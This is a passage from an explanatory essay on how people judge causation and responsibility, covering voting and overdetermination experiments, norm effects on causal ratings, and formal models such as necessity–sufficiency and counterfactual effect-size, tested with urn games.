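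A later experiment, reported by Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu in *Responsibility for influencing others*, found a much smaller effect. Participants read about clubs of five members in which a proposal needed three votes to pass. The measure gives each supporter 1 if three vote in favour, 1/2 if four do and 1/3 if all five do. But each extra vote lowered the 50 participants' ratings by only about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 10. The stories also showed which members could see another member's vote, and participants gave higher ratings to members whose votes others could see. That may have drawn attention away from the number of votes. Even so, such a small drop is hard to reconcile with the halving the measure gives when a fourth member votes in favour.

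Chockler and Halpern doubted whether a voter in a 100–99 win is as responsible as the only voter in a 1–0 win, although their measure gives both a responsibility of 1. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, asked 40 people to judge a similar pair of cases. In one committee a single vote passed the policy, and in another all five votes were necessary. On a 100-point scale, people rated the single vote about 22 points more important than one of the five. The lone voter had also gone against his party, so part of the difference may come from how surprising his vote was. But across 27 votes, a model that used both how close a vote was to being pivotal and the number of contributors predicted the ratings well.

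### When someone else would have stepped in

In the cases so far, even the people whose contributions were unnecessary did contribute. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) studies possible replacements that do nothing, like the assassin who lowered his rifle. In one version, a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together, and the village has other people in each trade who might have helped if one of the three had refused. Half the participants judged the craftspeople, and the other half judged gears in a machine with spare gears.

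In the first experiment, 100 participants held a contributor less responsible the more replacements there were, and the first replacement produced the largest drop. A second experiment varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson with four busy replacements was rated 69.5 out of 100 on average, and one with four mostly free replacements was rated 63.3. Wu and Gerstenberg conclude that people imagine asking the others one by one and estimate the chance that somebody would have agreed. The gears produced a similar pattern, so the effect does not depend on judging anyone's character.

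The differences were small, and not everyone showed them. Of the 50 people who judged craftspeople in the first experiment, 18 were better described by a model in which only the actual contribution counts. The Chockler–Halpern measure can fit either pattern. If we count the changes needed to make every spare carpenter unavailable, the actual carpenter's responsibility falls with each spare. If we hold fixed that no spare carpenter worked on the ship, it stays at 1. The same choice determined whether Suzy's responsibility was 1/2 or 1.

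"If I don't do it, someone else will" is also a common excuse. Wu and Gerstenberg cite an experiment by Falk and Szech in which more people were willing to kill a mouse for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Ratings cannot settle the moral question of whether the excuse reduces guilt.

### Objections about blame and objections about causation

Suppose two assassins who know nothing of each other shoot a man at the same moment, and either wound would have killed him. Each gets 1/2, but nobody thinks that each is half guilty of murder. This is an objection about blame. As Lagnado and colleagues point out, sentences for murder do not shrink merely because there were more killers, and several people can be "fully" responsible without any of them being solely responsible. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge a similar conflict with American injury law, which can make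 either of two wrongdoers pay for the whole loss. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. (They mean closeness to being pivotal, not the psychologists' judgement beforehand.)

Renaming the measure answers the complaint about guilt but leaves open whether each of two fatal shots is less of a cause than a single one would have been. The results with colliding balls suggest not. People rated overdetermining balls as highly as balls that were both needed, whereas the measure gives 1/2 to each overdetermining ball and 1 to each needed one. In the team games, ratings did fall when other people's efforts were enough. One possible reason is that viewers of the films could see each ball push the target, whereas a player's score affects the team's result only through a rule.

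In a landslide, each voter's share of responsibility is close to zero. With two candidates and a winning margin of *m* votes, where *m* is odd, each supporter of the winner gets 2/(*m* + 1), so a margin of 1,000,001 gives each supporter 1/500,001. This is tolerable as a claim about causation, since Chockler and Halpern observe that we already call the cause of a lopsided victory "diffuse". As a measure of blame, it would assign almost none to each member of a huge, unanimous mob. The voting experiments used committees of three or five, so they provide little evidence about crowds, though the nearly flat ratings in the study by Hu and colleagues show no sign of a rapid fall towards zero. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has argued that people have a reason to vote because they earn partial credit for the result, but that reason would be very weak if credit shrank as fast as the formula implies.

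Each run in the 5–2 game gets 1/3 whichever inning it came in, though Wu and Gerstenberg cite research suggesting that people may give more credit to a deciding goal in the last minute than to an early one. Chockler and Halpern also consider unequal effort. In their example, a porch that can bear 999 pounds gives way under two people's garbage, 900 pounds from the first and 100 from the second. They put each person's responsibility at 1/2, but both loads were needed, so their formula gives each 1. They propose weighting each event by its size, then dividing its weight by the sum of that weight and the weight of whatever else must change for the outcome to depend on it. Nothing else has to change here, so the weighted version still gives both people 1. It would give them 0.9 and 0.1 only if either load could have broken the porch alone.

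Participants care about the size of a contribution. In the triangle game, a player who missed the permitted range by a little got less blame for a loss than one who missed it by more, even though both had failed and the team's result was the same.

Knowledge and intention bear mainly on blame, and Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intention out. They account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, only one rifle is loaded with a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired it has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor whose drug kills a patient can have a responsibility of 1 and no blame, unless the doctor ought to have known the danger.

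Researchers have tested how intention affects people's judgements, as in the studies of the man who orders an attack and the man who carries it out. In *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg have since combined a person's causal role with inferences about what that person intended. The committee experiments offer some evidence that people keep causal and moral questions partly separate. Langenhoff and colleagues found that a vote's importance to the outcome mattered more when people judged responsibility, while how surprising the vote was mattered more when they judged whether it was wrong.

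## How norms and expectations change causal judgements

People hold a voter more responsible for a result when the vote was unexpected. Surprise also affects how they rate causes that involve no choices. When lightning sets fire to a dry forest, people say that the lightning caused the fire and seldom mention the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed it just as much. This is another example of causal selection, which covers both picking out one cause and rating some acknowledged causes above others.

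People seem to rely on what is usual when they choose which condition to call the cause. Air normally contains oxygen, but lightning seldom strikes a given tree, so people tend to blame a fire on the lightning rather than the oxygen. If people regularly struck matches in a place that almost never had oxygen, and a fire started on the one day it did, they would presumably blame the oxygen.

### The gardener, the Queen and the missing pens

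Suppose a gardener neglects his plants and they die. They would have lived if he had watered them, but they would also have lived if the Queen of England had. Both failures therefore pass the but-for test. They also pass the NESS test, because the plants die only if nobody waters them, so each person's failure is a necessary part of the sufficient set. Process theories cannot separate the two either. Yet people blame the gardener's neglect and find it absurd to say that the Queen's killed the plants. The obvious difference is that watering was the gardener's job.

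Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) compares two people who do the same thing. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors have to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, although the receptionist keeps reminding the professors not to. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants agreed much more that Professor Smith caused the problem than that the assistant did.

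The professor and the assistant each took one pen, and the receptionist would have had a pen if either had not. The professor broke a rule but did nothing unusual, since professors and assistants both took pens regularly. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes several follow-up studies. When the story allows professors to take pens, people are less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. When assistants have permission but never take pens, and professors lack permission but always do, people still tend to blame the professor. In another study, people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia gave opposing causal judgements about those who carried them out.

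Icard and colleagues distinguish statistical norms, which concern what usually happens, from prescriptive norms, which concern what ought to happen. Because both affect causal judgements in much the same way, Icard and colleagues combine them into a single notion of normality. An event is abnormal to the extent that it is unlikely or breaks a rule. Halpern used a similar notion to stop his formal definition from counting the unneeded antidote as a cause.

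How normal one event is can also affect how strongly people judge another to be a cause. In a 2015 study by Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues, Alex would win a game if a coin landed heads and his two dice added up to more than a set number. He got heads and rolled a 12. When he needed more than 2, the roll was almost certain to succeed, and people readily said that he won because of the coin. When he needed more than 11, they were less inclined to say so, although the coin landed heads in both cases. The effect disappeared when Alex could win with either the coin or the dice.

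### The effect reverses when either cause is enough

Icard and colleagues used stories about Suzy, who always does what she should, and Billy, who sometimes breaks a rule. In one story, both enter a room with a motion detector. In some versions the detector goes off only if two people are there, and in others one person is enough. The versions also differ in whether Billy is supposed to be there. Three other stories involved a collapsing bridge, information lost from a computer network and a car that starts.

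The researchers recruited 480 Americans online and kept the 426 who correctly answered questions about the rule and the story. Each participant read one version of one story and rated agreement with a statement such as "Billy caused the motion detector to go off" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A second experiment, in which 370 of 480 recruits passed the checks, used events that were likely or unlikely instead of permitted or forbidden.

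| Kind of norm | Structure | Mean rating when the event was normal | Mean rating when it was abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Both needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Prescriptive | Either enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Statistical | Both needed | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Statistical | Either enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

When the outcome needed both events, people rated an abnormal event as more of a cause, which Icard and colleagues call abnormal inflation. When either event was enough, people rated an abnormal event as less of a cause, which they call abnormal deflation. Deflation was the smaller effect, at somewhat less than one point on the seven-point scale, but it appeared for both kinds of norm.

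Every version in which one person is enough for the outcome is a case of overdetermination, because both Suzy and Billy enter the room. When Billy was allowed to be there, his average rating in these versions was 4.18, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. In the matching versions where both people were needed, it was below the midpoint, although the but-for test counts him as a cause only in those. The test therefore gets the order of the two averages wrong. But a rating of 4.18 is also much weaker than the usual philosophical verdict that both fires were clearly causes.

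Suppose either fire is enough to destroy the farmhouse, and fire B is a farmer's lawful bonfire that got out of control. If deflation carries over to fires, people would, oddly, rate fire A as slightly less of a cause if an arsonist had set it than if it had been another lawful bonfire. If arsonists had set both fires, deflation would apply to both equally.

### Necessity and sufficiency, weighted by normality

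Icard and colleagues predicted deflation from a mathematical model before they looked for it. Their necessity–sufficiency model assumes that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives to what happened, and that normal alternatives come to mind more readily. The model scores event C as a cause of an outcome by repeating a short procedure many times.

1. Imagine the situation again and decide at random whether C occurs. The more normal C is, the more often it occurs.
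2. If C does not occur, keep the other facts as they actually were and check whether the outcome disappears. This tests whether C was necessary.
3. If C does occur, let the other facts vary and check whether the outcome follows. This tests whether C is sufficient.

The score is the proportion of these trials in which C passes the test. With P(C) for the probability of imagining that C occurs, it comes to

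score = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

When either event would have been enough and both occurred, each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, so the score is P(C). A less normal event therefore gets a lower score, which is the deflation effect. When both events are needed, each has a necessity of 1, and its sufficiency is the probability that the other event also occurs. Since that probability is less than 1, the score falls when C is imagined more often, because sufficiency then gets more weight.

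### Correlation across imagined alternatives

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose a different calculation, the counterfactual effect-size model, which does not test necessity and sufficiency separately.

1. Imagine many versions of the situation, and in each one decide at random whether each background event occurs.
2. Use the causal rule to work out the outcome in each version.
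3. Calculate how strongly the candidate event and the outcome are correlated across all the versions.

In general, the model measures how much changing the event would change the outcome, averaged over many sets of circumstances. This equals the correlation between the event and the outcome as long as nothing else influences both.

Quillien and Lucas also assume that the alternatives people imagine stay fairly close to what actually happened. Each event keeps its actual value with probability *s*, and otherwise people imagine it afresh according to its usual probability. If *s* is 0, the alternatives do not depend on what actually happened.

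We can compare the models using a case with no anchoring, where event A has a probability of 0.1, event B has a probability of 0.9, and both occur. Out of 100 imagined versions of the case, both events occur in 9, only A in 1, only B in 81 and neither in 9.

If either event is enough, the outcome occurs in all 100 versions except the 9 with neither event. B matches the outcome in 99 versions, all but the one where A occurs alone, and its correlation with the outcome is about 0.94. A differs from the outcome in the 81 versions where B occurs alone, and its correlation is about 0.10. If both events are needed, the outcome occurs only in the 9 versions that contain both. A then matches the outcome in 99 versions, while B differs from it in 81.

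When A has a probability of 0.1 and B has a probability of 0.9, the necessity–sufficiency model gives them causal strengths of 0.1 and 0.9 if either is enough for the outcome. If both are needed, A's causal strength is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99 and B's is (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19.

| Structure | Event | Necessity–sufficiency model | Effect-size model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either enough | A, unlikely | 0.10 | 0.10 |
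| Either enough | B, likely | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Both needed | A, unlikely | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Both needed | B, likely | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Both models reproduce the reversal, and neither gives an overdetermining event a score of zero. Under the but-for test, fire A is not a cause, because the house would still have burned from fire B. The effect-size model also includes cases in which fire B never started, and in those cases whether the house burns depends on fire A. The necessity–sufficiency model takes into account that fire A was enough by itself. A theory of how people judge causes can therefore use counterfactuals throughout and still count both fires as causes, as long as it includes more than one alternative.

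Anchoring reduces this advantage. When two events each have an even chance of occurring and there is no anchoring, the effect-size model gives each a score of about 0.58, whether either is enough or both are needed. This agrees with the experiments on colliding balls, where people rated overdetermining balls and jointly needed balls alike. With *s* at 0.73, the value Quillien and Lucas estimated in their own experiments, the scores become about 0.34 if either event is enough and 0.68 if both are needed. The model behaves more like the but-for test the more closely people keep to what actually happened. The necessity–sufficiency model also gives overdetermining events a lower score than jointly needed ones, 0.5 against 0.75.

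Neither model explains why Billy's rock gets no credit for breaking the bottle. In imagined versions where Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's rock breaks the bottle, so his throw is correlated with the shattering. Quillien and Lucas suggest that people have probably excluded a preempted event before they start comparing causes. If so, the models need a separate account of how people decide what counts as a cause, such as a theory that holds other facts fixed or traces a process.

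### Drawing balls from urns

In the simplest structures, the two models usually make the same prediction about which event people will rate higher. When either event is enough to produce the outcome, they differ over whether the rating of one event depends on the probability of the other. The necessity–sufficiency model gives an event with an even chance of occurring a rating of 0.5, whatever the probability of the other event. The effect-size model, with no anchoring, gives it 0.90 if the other event has a probability of 0.1 and 0.23 if that probability is 0.9. Kominsky's study of the coin and the dice found no such difference, but later experiments by Adam Morris and colleagues found that people rate an event higher when the alternative was unlikely.

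Quillien and Lucas designed a game to separate the models further. A player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws four coloured balls and wins. No single draw was necessary, because the other three would have been enough, so the necessity–sufficiency model predicts deflation, with higher ratings for the likely draws. The effect-size model predicts higher ratings for the unlikely draws. The likely urns usually supply two coloured balls, so winning usually depends on getting a third from one of the unlikely urns.

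After playing ten rounds, participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that the player won because of each draw. The 37 participants in the analysis gave the unlikely draws an average of 6.45 and the likely ones 5.35. An abnormal event can therefore get a higher rating even when it was unnecessary. Since overdetermination alone does not produce deflation, the deflation in the motion detector story must come from the structure of that case, where one person is enough.

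Two larger studies used three urns of 20 balls, containing 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls. A player drew from each urn and needed two coloured balls to win. In one study the player drew a coloured ball from all three urns, and people rated the draw from the middle urn highest as a cause of the win, at 6.52, against 5.52 for the unlikely draw and 5.12 for the likely one. In the other study the player drew coloured balls from only the unlikely and middle urns, and people rated the unlikely draw highest, at 7.65, against 6.36 for the middle urn. The urns and the rule were the same in both studies, so the difference must come from what actually happened. The effect-size model predicted the reversal only when it included anchoring.

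The ranking reversed in another urn game, where the necessity–sufficiency model matched the average ratings more closely, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.80. In a fourth study, a ball fell past a series of flippers, like those on a pinball table, into a winning bucket. The top flipper sent the ball to one side, and participants rated whether that caused the win. The rating was 7.11 when the flipper on the other side pointed away from a bucket and 4.95 when that flipper pointed towards one. The ball never touched the other flipper, so a theory based only on the physical process leading to the win would predict no difference.

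*Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) reports a test of a newer model, the Exogenous Sampler, which specifies the mental steps that produce a judgement. The model did as well as the leading ones, but all the models failed in some respect.

### Pairs of causes

Participants in these experiments rated one event at a time, but people often name several causes together, as when someone blames a fire on the dry season and the strong wind. In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) asked whether people judge such a pair as a unit or just combine their opinions of each cause.

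Their first experiment used the game with three urns and a player who drew a coloured ball from each. The 356 participants in the analysis rated each draw, each pair of draws and all three together. To extend the models to pairs, Konuk and colleagues treat "a coloured ball from both urns" as a single event that either occurs or does not. The table shows the resulting scores under the effect-size model with no anchoring.

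| Draws named as the cause | Chance of a coloured ball from each | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely urn | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Middle urn | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Likely urn | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Unlikely and middle | 0.05 and 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Unlikely and likely | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Middle and likely | 0.5 and 0.95 | 0.95 |

The unlikely and likely urns have the same score individually, so averaging or adding the scores of single draws would give "unlikely and middle" the same rating as "middle and likely". The model gives the second pair a far higher score, because most wins come from those two urns together. As the model predicts, participants rated "middle and likely" clearly above "unlikely and middle", although their ratings of the unlikely and likely draws did not differ significantly. Across the three pairs, average ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect-size model's predictions, 0.80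 with the necessity–sufficiency model's, and −0.65 with predictions made by averaging people's ratings of single draws.

The models got some details wrong. Participants put "unlikely and middle" above "unlikely and likely", which neither model predicted. They also preferred pairs to single draws more strongly than the models predicted, perhaps because a pair describes what happened more fully.

The second experiment, with 311 participants in the analysis, produced a win that was overdetermined by pairs. Urns A and B contained purple balls and urns C and D yellow ones, mixed with white balls. The player won by drawing two purple balls or two yellow balls:

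Win = (A and B) or (C and D).

The chance of drawing a coloured ball was 0.7 from urn A, 0.1 from B, 0.2 from C and 0.9 from D. In one round the player drew a coloured ball from each urn, so either the two purple balls or the two yellow ones would have been enough.

People rated the unlikely single draws, from B and C, higher than the likely ones, from A and D. The two unlikely draws had mean ratings of 5.31 and 5.19, which did not differ significantly. People rated pairs of one colour much higher (mean 7.02) than mixed pairs (mean 4.90), although B and C would have been the top pair if they had based their ratings of pairs on their ratings of single draws. The effect-size model matched the ratings in this round only moderately, with a correlation of 0.45, and wrongly ranked the mixed pair A and C above the purple pair. The necessity–sufficiency model's correlation was −0.18.

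These ratings also count against collectivism as an account of how people judge causes. The player would still have won with the yellow balls if the two purple ones had been removed, so the purple pair fails the but-for test. Removing one ball of each colour would have made the player lose, so a collectivist has to say that the mixed pairs were the causes. People preferred the same-coloured pairs, which were sufficient to win, in line with the idea behind the NESS test. Konuk and colleagues acknowledge that this preference may not be entirely about causes, since two balls of the same colour also look as though they belong together.

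In another round the player drew coloured balls from A, B and D and a white ball from C. The purple pair from A and B won the game, and the yellow ball from D contributed nothing. Of the 311 participants, 260 gave the purple pair the highest possible rating, and 171 gave the draw from D the lowest. Adding D to any cause lowered that cause's rating, so people do not simply prefer longer explanations. The models predicted the general pattern well, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.79, but their predicted ratings for causes that included D were too high.

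The models predicted people's ratings badly when the player lost. In one losing round all four balls were white, although one white ball from each colour would have been enough to lose. For this heavily overdetermined loss, the models' predictions correlated negatively with the ratings (−0.38 for the effect-size model and −0.42 for the necessity–sufficiency model). People rated white balls higher when they came from urns with few white balls, as if every white ball had been needed. They also rated groups of three white balls higher than pairs (7.37 versus 6.25).

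Konuk and colleagues suggest that people judge the causes of a loss as if losing meant drawing white from every urn, although they know that fewer white draws are enough to lose. They compare this with ordinary language, in which "the boys didn't do their homework" means that none of them did, not just that at least one didn't. When they added this assumption to the models, the correlations in this round rose to 0.82 and 0.87. But they introduced it to explain results that had surprised them, and fitted its strength to the same data. Without it, the models' correlations with the average ratings over all four rounds were only 0.26 and 0.02.

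The failure matters for the farmhouse because its survival would also be a negative outcome, one that happens only if neither fire burns. A model that can predict how people explain the house's destruction may not predict how they would explain its survival. In earlier experiments with colliding balls, however, the ordinary rule worked for negative outcomes in the simple structure where either cause is enough. The failure seems to arise when the rule for success contains an "and".

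### A concept, a bias or a way of speaking

Researchers agree that norms affect the answers people give but disagree about why. Knobe, in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, argues that moral considerations are part of the basic abilities people use to understand the world. Icard and colleagues defend a version of this view in which norms determine which alternatives people imagine, and everyone then judges causes by the same procedure. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, go further and argue that the ordinary concept of causation is itself normative, at least when people apply it to agents. On this view, saying that Professor Smith caused the problem is close to saying that he is responsible for it.

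The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues treat the effect as a bias in which people exaggerate the causal role of someone who has behaved badly because they want to blame that person. Others explain the effect by how people talk. Everyone knows that assistants may take pens, so someone asked about the shortage would mention the professor, because that is the useful thing to point out. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argue that "caused" can refer narrowly to the process that links two events or broadly to who is accountable, and that participants often answer the question about accountability.

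Abnormal deflation is hard to explain on several of these accounts. If people raised causal ratings to blame someone, Billy's rating should rise when he breaks a rule, whether or not Suzy's presence alone was enough to set off the detector. His rule-breaking is also worth mentioning in both versions. Yet his rating falls when either person alone is enough. Icard and colleagues accept that blame may still play some part. In their story about starting a car, the only one with a good outcome, breaking a rule raised the rating less. People may be reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit for a good result, a motive the model leaves out.

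Güver and Kneer (2023), in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, defend the bias explanation. They adapt a Swiss court case in which Mark is rollerblading on a footpath behind Lauren. A cat jumps out, Lauren steps aside to avoid it, and Mark crashes into her. It seems natural to say that the cat caused the accident, but if the law forbids skating on the path, it becomes more tempting to say that Mark did. Güver and Kneer found that breaking a rule raised causal ratings even when the rule was silly or had nothing to do with the harm.

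Pointless rules are awkward for the view that causation is a matter of responsibility, since breaking one does not seem to make anyone more responsible for an injury. They can also be awkward for the view that norms guide which alternatives people imagine. Suppose a local rule required skaters to wear green socks, and Mark wore red ones and crashed into Lauren. The most natural way to imagine him obeying the rule is to picture him in green socks, and he still crashes into her. A defender of the second view could reply that breaking the rule makes everything Mark did that day seem abnormal, including the skating, but this makes the theory harder to test.

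Deflation and the silly-norm effect therefore support different explanations, and both may apply to the same people. A blame-driven bias would strengthen abnormal inflation when both events are needed and weaken deflation when either is enough, which may be one reason why deflation is smaller. The statistical results are harder to attribute to blame, because nobody does wrong by drawing an unlikely ball from an urn.

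Güver and Kneer are mainly concerned with the law, where courts often claim to use the ordinary concept of causation. One English judge wrote that causation should be understood as "the man in the street" would understand it, and Scalia relied on ordinary meaning in *Burrage*. Formalist legal scholars think that a judge who names a proximate cause is describing a causal fact, while realists think the judge is making a policy decision and presenting it as a causal one. In 2021, after analysing a large number of American cases, Joshua Knobe and the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro concluded instead that judges who apply the doctrine of proximate cause engage in "ordinary causal reasoning". If such reasoning takes account of norms, a judge can describe causes sincerely and still be influenced by who broke a rule.

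This would explain why some lawyers see proximate cause as a factual question and others see it as a moral one, but it would not justify the practice. A rule against speeding exists partly to prevent crashes, so a court has reason to give weight to a speeding driver's offence when a crash occurs. Jurors following their ordinary sense of "cause" may also give weight to the colour of a skater's socks without noticing, though a court has no similar reason to do so.
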